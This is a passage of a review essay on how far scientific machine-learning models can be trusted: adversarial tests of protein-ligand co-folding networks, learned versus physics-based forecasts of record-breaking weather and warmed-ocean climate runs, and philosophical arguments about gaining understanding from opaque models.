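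CDK2 with ATP was in the networks' training data, and Masters and colleagues then repeated the tests on a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein, and the other three networks predicted almost the same pose through every change. The researchers then altered 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on all of them. When the confidence score was above 80, the ligand was in the right place in 78 percent of predictions before the changes and still in that place in 42 to 52 percent afterwards. The proportion of poses that stayed the same hardly depended on the confidence score, so the score did not reveal the errors.

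Changes to the ligand had more effect. In one series, the team added methyl groups to glucose, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its protein. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket as the groups accumulated, and Boltz-1 responded most slowly. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar had an 81 percent chance of still being bound at that point, and only 6 percent after the second group, so Chai-1 probably moved it out too early.

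In another series of tests, researchers replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positive groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. The simulations never reproduced the original pose. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket once it had three positive charges, and the other two networks barely moved it. None of these predictions contained overlapping atoms or distorted bonds, so geometry checks would have passed them all.

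Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the case against the predictions depends on chemical reasoning and simulation. The networks also have no output for a ligand that does not bind. They always place it somewhere, and only a low confidence score could indicate that the placement is doubtful.

Masters and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the inputs. The networks look up related natural proteins, and a protein with 11 changed residues still has the same relatives, which leaves much of the input unchanged. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm by inspecting the networks. With Vina, a chemist could look at the score's separate terms and see which one had kept the ligand in place. Finding the networks' error required only changing an input and watching the output, without access to the weights, but their opacity made the error much harder to explain.

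### Later tests and newer models

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) ran a similar test on whole proteins. They replaced between 5 and 70 percent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing replacements likely to ruin the fold. With 40 percent replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Its confidence fell slowly. With 20 percent replaced, the average confidence score was 0.62, still above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence.

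Feldman and colleagues did not verify the effects of their changes by experiment either. Natural proteins that differ in 40 percent of their residues often share a fold because evolution has eliminated the changes that would destroy it. AlphaFold's training data consist almost entirely of proteins that have passed this selection. Deliberately damaged proteins differ from them in kind, so neither a confidence score nor a conformal interval based on natural proteins is guaranteed to be reliable for them.

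They recommend comparing AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold, a network that predicts from a single sequence without looking up related ones. ESMFold's predictions changed much sooner, at between 20 and 40 percent replacement, so a disagreement between the two could alert a protein designer to a possible error. However, ESMFold is less accurate, and nobody knows whether its altered structures were right.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested accuracy on 2,600 ordinary complexes that appeared after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix, and measured how closely each resembled anything in the training data. All four networks did worse as the resemblance fell. Boltz-2, a newer network with almost two more years of training data, was not noticeably better on unfamiliar complexes. The high scores on the PoseBusters set look less impressive because 87 percent of its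 complexes closely resemble something the networks trained on.

Confidence scores helped somewhat in telling right poses from wrong ones. Given equal numbers of each, where guessing would sort 50 percent correctly, Boltz-1's score sorted 70 to 90 percent correctly and the other networks' scores less than 75 percent. The scores worked about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones. But the best cutoff differed between networks, at 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, and Škrinjar and colleagues needed the correct poses to find them. Generating more candidates was less useful, because the pose each network ranked first among its 25 for a complex was usually not much better than one chosen at random.

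IsoDDE produced the strongest 2026 result on unfamiliar complexes. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced the model in February. It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in Škrinjar and colleagues' collection, which makes it doubtful that poor performance on new complexes is a permanent limit of learned models. However, Scientific American reported that the company is not sharing the model, so outside researchers cannot check how its predictions change when they alter binding sites. Public models are being tested this month in a blind challenge run by OpenBind, a project that produces open data on how ligands bind. The challenge covers 400 compounds and a Zika virus protein, with final entries due on 16 December, according to Blopig's *The First OpenBind Blind Challenge*.

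### Docking and simulation as a second opinion

Masters and colleagues advise checking important predictions with physics-based methods. These methods make different mistakes from the networks, so they can reveal the networks' errors, but they also have serious limits.

Docking depends on having the right protein shape. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the experimental shape of the protein with its ligand bound, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. In practice, nobody has that shape before the experiment. When the program used AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead, its accuracy fell on unfamiliar complexes, as AlphaFold 3's had. Both methods then rely on the same predicted shape, so an error in it can make both wrong.

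Simulation can test a pose more thoroughly. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to find structures that Boltz-2 produces only rarely and to estimate their probabilities. For MEK1 with its inhibitor, the network gave the known pose a probability of 92 percent and a second pose, with one ring of the ligand turned, about 8 percent. No experiment has shown the second pose. A force field put its energy about 6 kilocalories per mole above that of the known pose, with no energy minimum where the ligand could settle. At room temperature, that gap alone would make the second pose roughly 25,000 times rarer than the known one. Hasyim concludes that the second pose is an artifact of Boltz-2, perhaps copied from the way ATP-like molecules sit in the same pocket.

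The same check supported Boltz-2 in another case. The protein p38α has two pockets, and one ligand prefers the main pocket when it is alone but moves to the other when a second drug is present. Boltz-2 predicted both arrangements correctly, and the network and the force field gave consistent results for the barrier the ligand must cross to leave its pocket. Both arrangements were in the training data, though, so these results don't show that the network could predict such arrangements for a new protein.

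Hasyim also found that the range of Boltz-2's outputs is a poor guide to how much a real molecule varies. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45 percent of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025 percent chance of leaving its folded state. Someone who generated a thousand structures would probably see nearly identical folds and might take their agreement as evidence that the protein is rigid.

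## How the two kinds of model do on weather without precedent

The pendulum network that learned only from swings below 20 degrees had no sound basis for predicting a swing of 90 degrees. Critics expect learned weather models to fail in the same way on weather outside their training data, and physics-based models to keep working because the laws of motion and heat still hold. Weather is a good test of this because a warming climate keeps producing record-breaking weather.

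### How forecasters make the two kinds of forecast

Both kinds of model usually start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Observations have gaps, so forecasting centres take a recent short forecast from a physics-based model and correct it toward the latest measurements. The result, called an analysis, gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a grid.

A physics-based model solves the equations of motion forward in short time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the best-known one. Its most detailed forecast is called HRES. ECMWF also runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting states, because nobody knows the true state exactly. This set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each run is a member.

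In a learned model, a network replaces the equations. GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. Researchers train most such networks on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced by combining decades of old observations with a physics-based model. Most learned forecasts depend on physics-based models for both their training data and their starting conditions. Networks that forecast directly from observations have only recently appeared.

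Learned models forecast very well on average. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that GraphCast beat HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a learned model that produces ensembles, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. But these scores cover all days and places, so they mostly reflect ordinary weather.

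### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked only at record-breaking weather. They used ERA5 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at each land grid point outside Antarctica. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The number of separate weather events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

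The comparison covered HRES and three learned models from 2023 (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi), as well as operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but for record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it predicts). The results for 2018 were similar.

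The learned models' forecasts were usually too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too weak in record wind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts could hardly go beyond that record. HRES also underestimated record heat and wind, but much less, and its error for record cold hardly changed with the margin. The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, as networks trained on the same data often do.

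Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical laws let HRES extrapolate. However, a network trained in the usual way would forecast too few record-breaking events even if it had learned the atmosphere perfectly.

### Why squared error leads to the average outcome

Suppose that, given everything known today, Saturday's temperature will be 30 degrees with probability 0.9 or 40 degrees with probability 0.1. If a forecaster has to give a single number x, the expected squared error is

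0.9 × (x − 30)² + 0.1 × (x − 40)² = 9 + (x − 31)²

The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast x is 31, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore pushes its forecast toward 31, even though 31 is not one of the two possible temperatures.

Over many such Saturdays, a forecast of 31 has a mean squared error of 9, and a forecast of 40 has one of 90. If someone scores only the Saturdays that turn out hot, the forecast of 31 has a squared error of 81 and the forecast of 40 has an error of zero. A forecaster who always said 40 would get a perfect score on this test despite being wrong nine times out of ten. Counting only the forecasts made before extreme events rewards forecasters for always predicting extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

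Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by separately scoring only cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Choosing cases this way doesn't reward false alarms, and HRES still did better.

### How the score changes the ranking

In October 2026 Zhang and other statisticians published *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which re-examines the question. It compares HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer model, Aurora, on forecasts for 2022, using the same definition of a record and several different scores.

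When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind, as in the earlier study. They then used a version of squared error that gives weight only to values beyond the old record and also counts false alarms. At longer lead times, HRES came last. This score penalizes false alarms more than misses of the same size. If a forecast is 2 degrees above the old record and the outcome is 2 degrees below it, the penalty is 12. If the forecast and outcome are reversed, the penalty is 4.

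The models make different kinds of mistakes. The table, calculated from the study's error rates, shows how many records each model forecast correctly, and how many false alarms it gave, for every 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Heat: correct / false | Cold: correct / false | Wind: correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
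| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

The learned models forecast between about 10% and 60% of the number of records that occurred. HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records but 50% too many heat records.

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If we count only misses and false alarms, HRES is the better guide to record heat when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Otherwise Aurora is better. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result for AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model. HRES was more valuable where protection cost little compared with the possible loss, and AIFS where it cost a lot.

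Another score first adjusts each model's forecasts using the outcomes, so it measures only how well the forecasts separate record days from other days. HRES no longer led consistently on this score. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain similar amounts of information about records and differ mostly in how often they forecast them.

This explains much of the conflict between earlier studies, but averaging can't fully explain why HRES did better on observed records. HRES calculates one possible outcome and doesn't always predict the extreme. In the Saturday example, a model that forecast 40 in a random tenth of cases and 30 otherwise would have a mean squared error on the hot days of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, which is worse than the 81 for always forecasting 31. To do better on record days than a model that forecasts the average, a model must either forecast too many extremes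 or have some skill at predicting when they will occur. HRES did forecast too many heat records, but it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records.

Two of the earlier results also suggest that the learned models had a real weakness. The gap on records was widest at short lead times, when there is least uncertainty to average over. GraphCast also did not beat HRES on cases where both models forecast a record. Those cases were chosen without looking at the outcome, so if GraphCast had forecast the true average outcome, it would have had the smallest expected squared error. Some of HRES's advantage may still come from the scoring, because Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that they compared every model with analyses closely tied to HRES, which slightly favours it.

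### Forecasts that give probabilities

A forecaster can avoid having to choose between 31 and 40 by stating the probability of each. Some learned models now do this by producing ensembles. The developers of one of them, Google's WeatherNext 2, trained it on the continuous ranked probability score:

score = (average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

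Lower scores are better, and the second term lowers the score of an ensemble that is more spread out. Suppose Saturday has a 90% chance of reaching 30 degrees and a 10% chance of reaching 40, and an ensemble has nine members at 30 and one at 40. Its score is 0.1 if the temperature turns out to be 30 and 8.1 if it is 40, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.9. A single forecast of 31 has an expected score of 1.8, and the best single forecast, 30, has an expected score of 1. Training a network on this score therefore favors forecasts that keep the one-in-ten chance of 40 degrees.

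Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's on heat over land in 2022. One was WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, which generates forecasts by diffusion. They counted how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in an ensemble, so that people using the ensemble would not have expected it.

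They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services seldom issue raw forecasts. For each grid point, the correction compares the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019 with what happened. It then shifts the ensemble's average, adjusts its spread, and draws new members from a bell curve.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records that occurred per 100 forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
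|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 148 | — |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 97 | 24% |

The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The third column measures calibration in the tail, or how well the stated probabilities of extreme events match how often they occur. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives a 10 percent chance of a record in each of 1,000 cases, about 100 records should occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record occurs and 0 if it does not. The improvement is relative to the raw physics-based ensemble.

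The simple correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about WeatherNext 2's level. Most of those misses therefore came from errors already visible in past forecasts, mainly ensemble members that were too close together and too cool, so they don't show that the equations fail in record heat. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and both learned models gave better probabilities overall.

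In the heatwave of 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in the raw physics-based ensemble made only 36 hours ahead, and again in the one made 12 hours ahead. The learned models, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models did clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analyses, which the models' developers had used for fine-tuning. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight Greenwich time. At 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, but by smaller margins. At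 those stations, 50 to 52 percent of records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the raw physics-based ensemble.

The study covers one year and one variable, and temperature is unusually smooth in space and time. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution, and Google has released WeatherNext 3. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that learned models extrapolate poorly, but they show that any such weakness did not make the models' probabilities for record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. This is strong evidence, at least for heat, against the claim that learned models must fail on record-breaking weather.

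Training a network to produce probabilities seems to matter. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) instead made ensembles by adding small disturbances to the starting conditions of networks trained to give single forecasts. This brought the networks closer to the skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but they did not match it. They did better on extreme temperatures than on extreme rain.

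Messori and colleagues found a similar pattern in 73 published comparisons. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events and on records. Results for extreme rain were mixed. The count excluded preprints, such as the one by Wessel and colleagues. Single cases can be misleading. For the North American freeze of February 2021, one study found that the learned model Aurora fell increasingly behind a physics-based model over a week, while another found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES at several lead times.

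### Tropical cyclones

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat because their strongest winds cover a small area. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2, under its research name FGN, on storms from 2025. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave the actual path a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. The operational GenCast did so for 78 percent.

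Both learned models underestimated the peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error was below 10 percent. The learned models may have picked up part of this error from their training data, ERA5, which itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Their storms were closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the more detailed analyses used for fine-tuning.

The models still reproduced the link between a storm's wind and its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analyses. FGN's training score treated each variable and place separately, so it didn't directly reward getting the relationship between wind and pressure right. The models seem to have learned a physical regularity, although this doesn't show that they learned the mechanism behind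 it.

### Learning from other regions

Weather that breaks records in one place is often ordinary in another. A temperature of 40°C broke records in London but would not in Baghdad. A learned model might therefore forecast a local record from what it learned about another region, without extrapolating.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) tested whether a network called FourCastNet could forecast "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers removed all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes, from the training data. Retrained from scratch, the network could not forecast Category 5 storms. But when they removed the strong storms from just one ocean, either the Atlantic or the Pacific, the network had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there.

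Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, call this translocation. They think it explains GraphCast's forecast of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. According to ERA5, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city. The highest value there in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast 55 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately.

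Sun and colleagues found many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north in the training data. They also measured how much each part of GraphCast's input affected its forecast for Dubai, and found some influence from places as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This shows that distant information could have reached the forecast, but not that GraphCast had learned from distant storms. Retraining it without those storms would be a proper test of that, but it was too expensive.

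GraphCast did poorly on the most extreme storms of this type in the hemisphere, those with more than 90 millimetres of precipitation in 12 hours. It would have had few stronger examples to learn from in any region. Hassanzadeh nevertheless called the ability to learn from other regions "an encouraging finding that was not expected" (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

This makes local records a weaker test of extrapolation than they seem. Some of the records in these studies were also not new to the networks. Aurora's training data, for example, included 2018 to 2020, which came after the period used to define the records. Accurate forecasts of local records are useful whatever makes them accurate, but they don't show how a network will behave in conditions that have never occurred anywhere on Earth.

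### When the whole ocean warms

Climate projections require models to simulate conditions without precedent. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests learned climate models under common rules. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models from six groups. With one partial exception, the groups trained the learned parts on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The models then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024, given observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice.

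The rules did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when events such as large El Niños happened. The models could still learn about warming from the ocean temperatures.

Most of the models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than CM4, a conventional physics-based model, did. The comparison favours them because they were trained on ERA5, while CM4 had not been adjusted to fit it. In the harder test, Henn and colleagues raised the temperature of the whole ocean surface by 2 or 4 degrees. Nobody has observed such a world, so the researchers compared the results with CM4 and with established theory. Land should warm more than the ocean, mainly because the air over it is drier.

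| Learned model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Captured fairly well | Higher-resolution version close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

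In November 2026 Gavin Schmidt described the responses as "very diverse and mostly unreliable". They were certainly diverse, and "mostly unreliable" is fair for the group as a whole, but at least two models gave a plausible pattern of surface warming. One was the hybrid NeuralGCM, whose 2023 version had failed when the sea was 4 degrees warmer. The other, DLESyM, has no physics-based solver, so this test doesn't strictly require one. However, DLESyM's sea-temperature input was also filled in over land and raised there by the same amount, which may have improved its result.

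The three models in which the land cooled had also underestimated the warming from 2015 to 2024. With so few models this could be chance, but it suggests that testing a model on a held-out decade of modest warming can reveal some failures before anyone uses it for a much warmer climate.

*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) examines why ACE2.1 missed the warming. Earlier versions received carbon dioxide as an input and seem to have relied more on its steady rise than on ocean temperature. Without that input, the network didn't properly learn the trend from the ocean. In a physics-based model, the air warms when the ocean does, even if carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level, because the model's equations describe how heat moves from the ocean to the air.

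Some responses do carry over to a warmer world. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Bosong Zhang (2025) warmed the ocean by 2 degrees in earlier versions of ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle. All three increased global rainfall by roughly the amount that physics-based models predict, about 3 percent per degree. This is probably because today's weather already shows that warm air can hold more water than cold air and that very humid air produces more rain. The agreement may be partly luck, though, because the networks made opposing errors in how rain depends on humidity.

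Other responses were physically impossible to sustain. In cBottle, a warmer ocean made the planet gain more energy than it lost, so a sea free to respond would have kept warming without limit. ACE2 did better on small changes. In *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) warmed one patch of ocean at a time and found that the planet's energy balance responded in a physically consistent way. But ACE2 probably underestimated the response to past warming.

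Schmidt thinks the networks learn correlations and then make predictions as if those correlations will persist. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network trained on ordinary weather may keep the air near its old temperature when someone suddenly warms the sea. If carbon dioxide and sea temperature never vary separately in the training data, the network also has no basis for learning what carbon dioxide does beyond its effect on the ocean.

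Training on a wider range of climates helps, but data for climates that no one has observed must come from physics-based models. The emulator ACE2-SOM, trained on simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide, reproduced the extra warming over land that ACE2 had missed. But Clark (2024) reports in *ACE2-SOM* that when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, the emulator changed to the warmer climate unrealistically fast and violated conservation of energy. Schmidt describes a proposal to train emulators on simulations in which ocean temperatures vary almost at random. Such oceans could never exist, but they would break the correlation between one day's temperature and the next, which might help a network learn how the air responds to the sea.

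## Whether people can learn from a model they cannot read

A forecast of a heatwave can be accurate without explaining its cause. Scientists usually want to know the cause too, and critics say they can't learn it from a model nobody can read. Whether the critics are right depends on what counts as understanding, and on how far a fact about a neural network supports a claim about the world.

### Understanding as the ability to use a theory

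*Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, by Boge and de Regt, applies the philosopher Henk de Regt's influential account of scientific understanding to neural networks. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to people if its qualities help them use it, which depends on their training as well as on the theory. One sign of intelligibility is that they can recognise the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation.

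A physicist who knows the pendulum's equation can pass this test, because she can tell without solving it that a pendulum must swing more slowly on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. A network that predicts periods from angles does not allow this kind of reasoning, because its weights do not stand for anything in the pendulum. Boge and de Regt therefore doubt that such networks can provide understanding by themselves.

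Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that partly understanding a complex, accurate model can teach people more about a phenomenon than fully understanding a simple, inaccurate one. Boge and de Regt reply that when a model becomes completely unintelligible, people lose the rough grasp that lets them predict and control the phenomenon.

People can learn more by running a model than this reply implies. If the pendulum network also took the strength of gravity as an input, a student could try a few dozen values and learn to guess the effect of changing it. The student would still not know why gravity has that effect, and could explore only the inputs that someone had chosen to include.

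### Sullivan's reply: the missing evidence matters more

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that understanding is usually limited by link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, and seldom mainly by opacity. Sullivan's simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin requires a majority of its own kind.

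Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences about neighbors. To learn whether it arose that way in a real city, people need evidence about why residents moved. They would learn nothing more about the city by examining the code of a computer version of the model.

Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin moles, and doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Another, called Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests is a poor predictor of who will develop it. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.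 The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, partly from grooming and styles of photography. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but Sullivan finds almost no evidence for that link. People can learn much more from the mole network than from this one, so opacity can't explain the difference.

The mole network also shows a weakness in the argument. Dermatological evidence that a mole's appearance matters doesn't establish that the network looks at the mole. In 2018, members of the team that built the network reported that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. To reduce link uncertainty, someone had to find out what the network was responding to, and opacity makes that harder. Sullivan partly accepts this and relies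 on indirect tests to rule out such obvious proxies.

Another objection is that the outside evidence provides all the explanation and the network adds only predictions. Sullivan answers that the network is still useful once the link is established, and that it may find visual patterns that doctors have missed. But doctors can investigate a new pattern only if they can work out what it is.

### A concept that physicists already had

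Particle physics provides an unusually clear case of a network finding a concept that nobody gave it. When a short-lived particle decays, physicists can calculate its mass from the energies E and momenta **p** of what it decays into. For two products, in units where the speed of light is 1, the formula is

M² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |**p₁** + **p₂**|²

If two photons with 62.5 units of energy each fly in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and their invariant mass, M, is 125. If they flew in the same direction, M would be zero. When physicists plot M for many collisions, a new particle appears as a bump on a smooth curve.

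Boge and de Regt discuss a 2018 study by Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek, who trained a network to separate simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle from ordinary ones. The network received only basic measurements, but the researchers suspected that it was calculating the invariant mass from them. To check, they removed the peak in the mass distribution by weighting the collisions so that every mass counted equally. If 1,000 collisions had one mass and 10 had another, each of the 1,000 got a weight of 1/1,000 and each of the 10 a weight of 1/10. With these weights, the network, which had been very accurate, failed badly.

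The test worked because physicists already knew about invariant mass and could remove it. The other quantities they plotted changed little, so someone without the concept might not have noticed that anything was missing. If a network relied on a quantity that nobody had defined, physicists would not know what to remove. They would have an accurate network, perhaps with a new concept inside it, but they would not understand particles any better.

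Finding new phenomena this way is also difficult. Some physicists train a network called an autoencoder to compress each image of a spray of particles and then rebuild it. An image that it rebuilds badly may show something new. In simulations, this method picked out sprays from top quarks. But when another team trained the autoencoder on top quarks and tested it on picking out the ordinary sprays, it did worse than random choice. It seems to have been flagging complicated images, which in the earlier test were the top quarks. Boge and de Regt conclude that a reliable search needs some theory of what it is looking for. Having such a theory makes whatever the search finds easier to understand but less surprising.

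### From an explanation of a model to a claim about the world

Many researchers try to understand opaque models through post-hoc explanations. One of the simplest methods is gradient attribution, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose a network predicts a pendulum's period from its length and mass. At a length of one metre, adding a centimetre lengthens the predicted period by 0.01 seconds, and adding 10 grams has no effect. The attribution is large for length and zero for mass, so a reader might conclude that a pendulum's period depends on length and not on mass.

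Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion needs a premise that nobody has tested. The full inference is roughly this:

1. The network's predictions match what happens.
2. The explanation correctly reports how the network makes its predictions.
3. The network works in the same way as the phenomenon.
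4. Therefore, what the explanation reports is part of how the phenomenon works.

Researchers check the predictions against outcomes and the explanation against the network. Both can match perfectly even if the network works quite differently from the phenomenon. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations misdescribe the model, but Oh and Jin's argument applies even to a perfectly accurate explanation.

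New data sometimes show that a model has learned a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Attribution maps highlighted some regions outside the lungs, including the markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were right that the networks relied on the markers. But the markers predicted illness only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

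More data do not help if the misleading pattern holds everywhere. Suppose every pendulum ever measured has a mass in kilograms equal to its length in metres. One network could use the length and another the mass, and their predictions would agree on all of these pendulums. Attribution would correctly identify which variable each network uses, but to decide between the networks, someone would have to build a pendulum that breaks the pattern, such as a 4-kilogram weight on a one-metre rod. The network that uses length would predict a period of 2.01 seconds, and the one that uses mass would predict 4.01 seconds.

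A network that predicts every possible case correctly may still work differently from the thing it predicts. Sullivan mentions two ways to program a computer to calculate factorials. The programs follow different steps but always give the same answers, so nobody could tell from the answers which program produced them.

Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can at most suggest how a phenomenon might work. The suggestion needs outside support before it even counts as a serious hypothesis. That support could come from, for example, an established theory, evidence from similar systems whose workings are known, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. For the pendulum, Newton's laws would be enough support, because the mass cancels out of the equation of motion.

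One response is to build the phenomenon's structure into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did when they recovered the law of gravitation. Oh and Jin reply that this structure is an assumption people made about the world, and that the network can still work differently from the phenomenon within each part.

Their argument is sound, but it also applies to models people can read. Anyone can read Ptolemy's astronomy, and for centuries it predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles that do not exist. The transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law failed in a similar way, although people needed special tests to find out. Reading a model shows whether an explanation describes it correctly, but not whether the world works the same way.

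### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people something from a neural network's internals used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) had already found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) then looked for concepts that people did not have.

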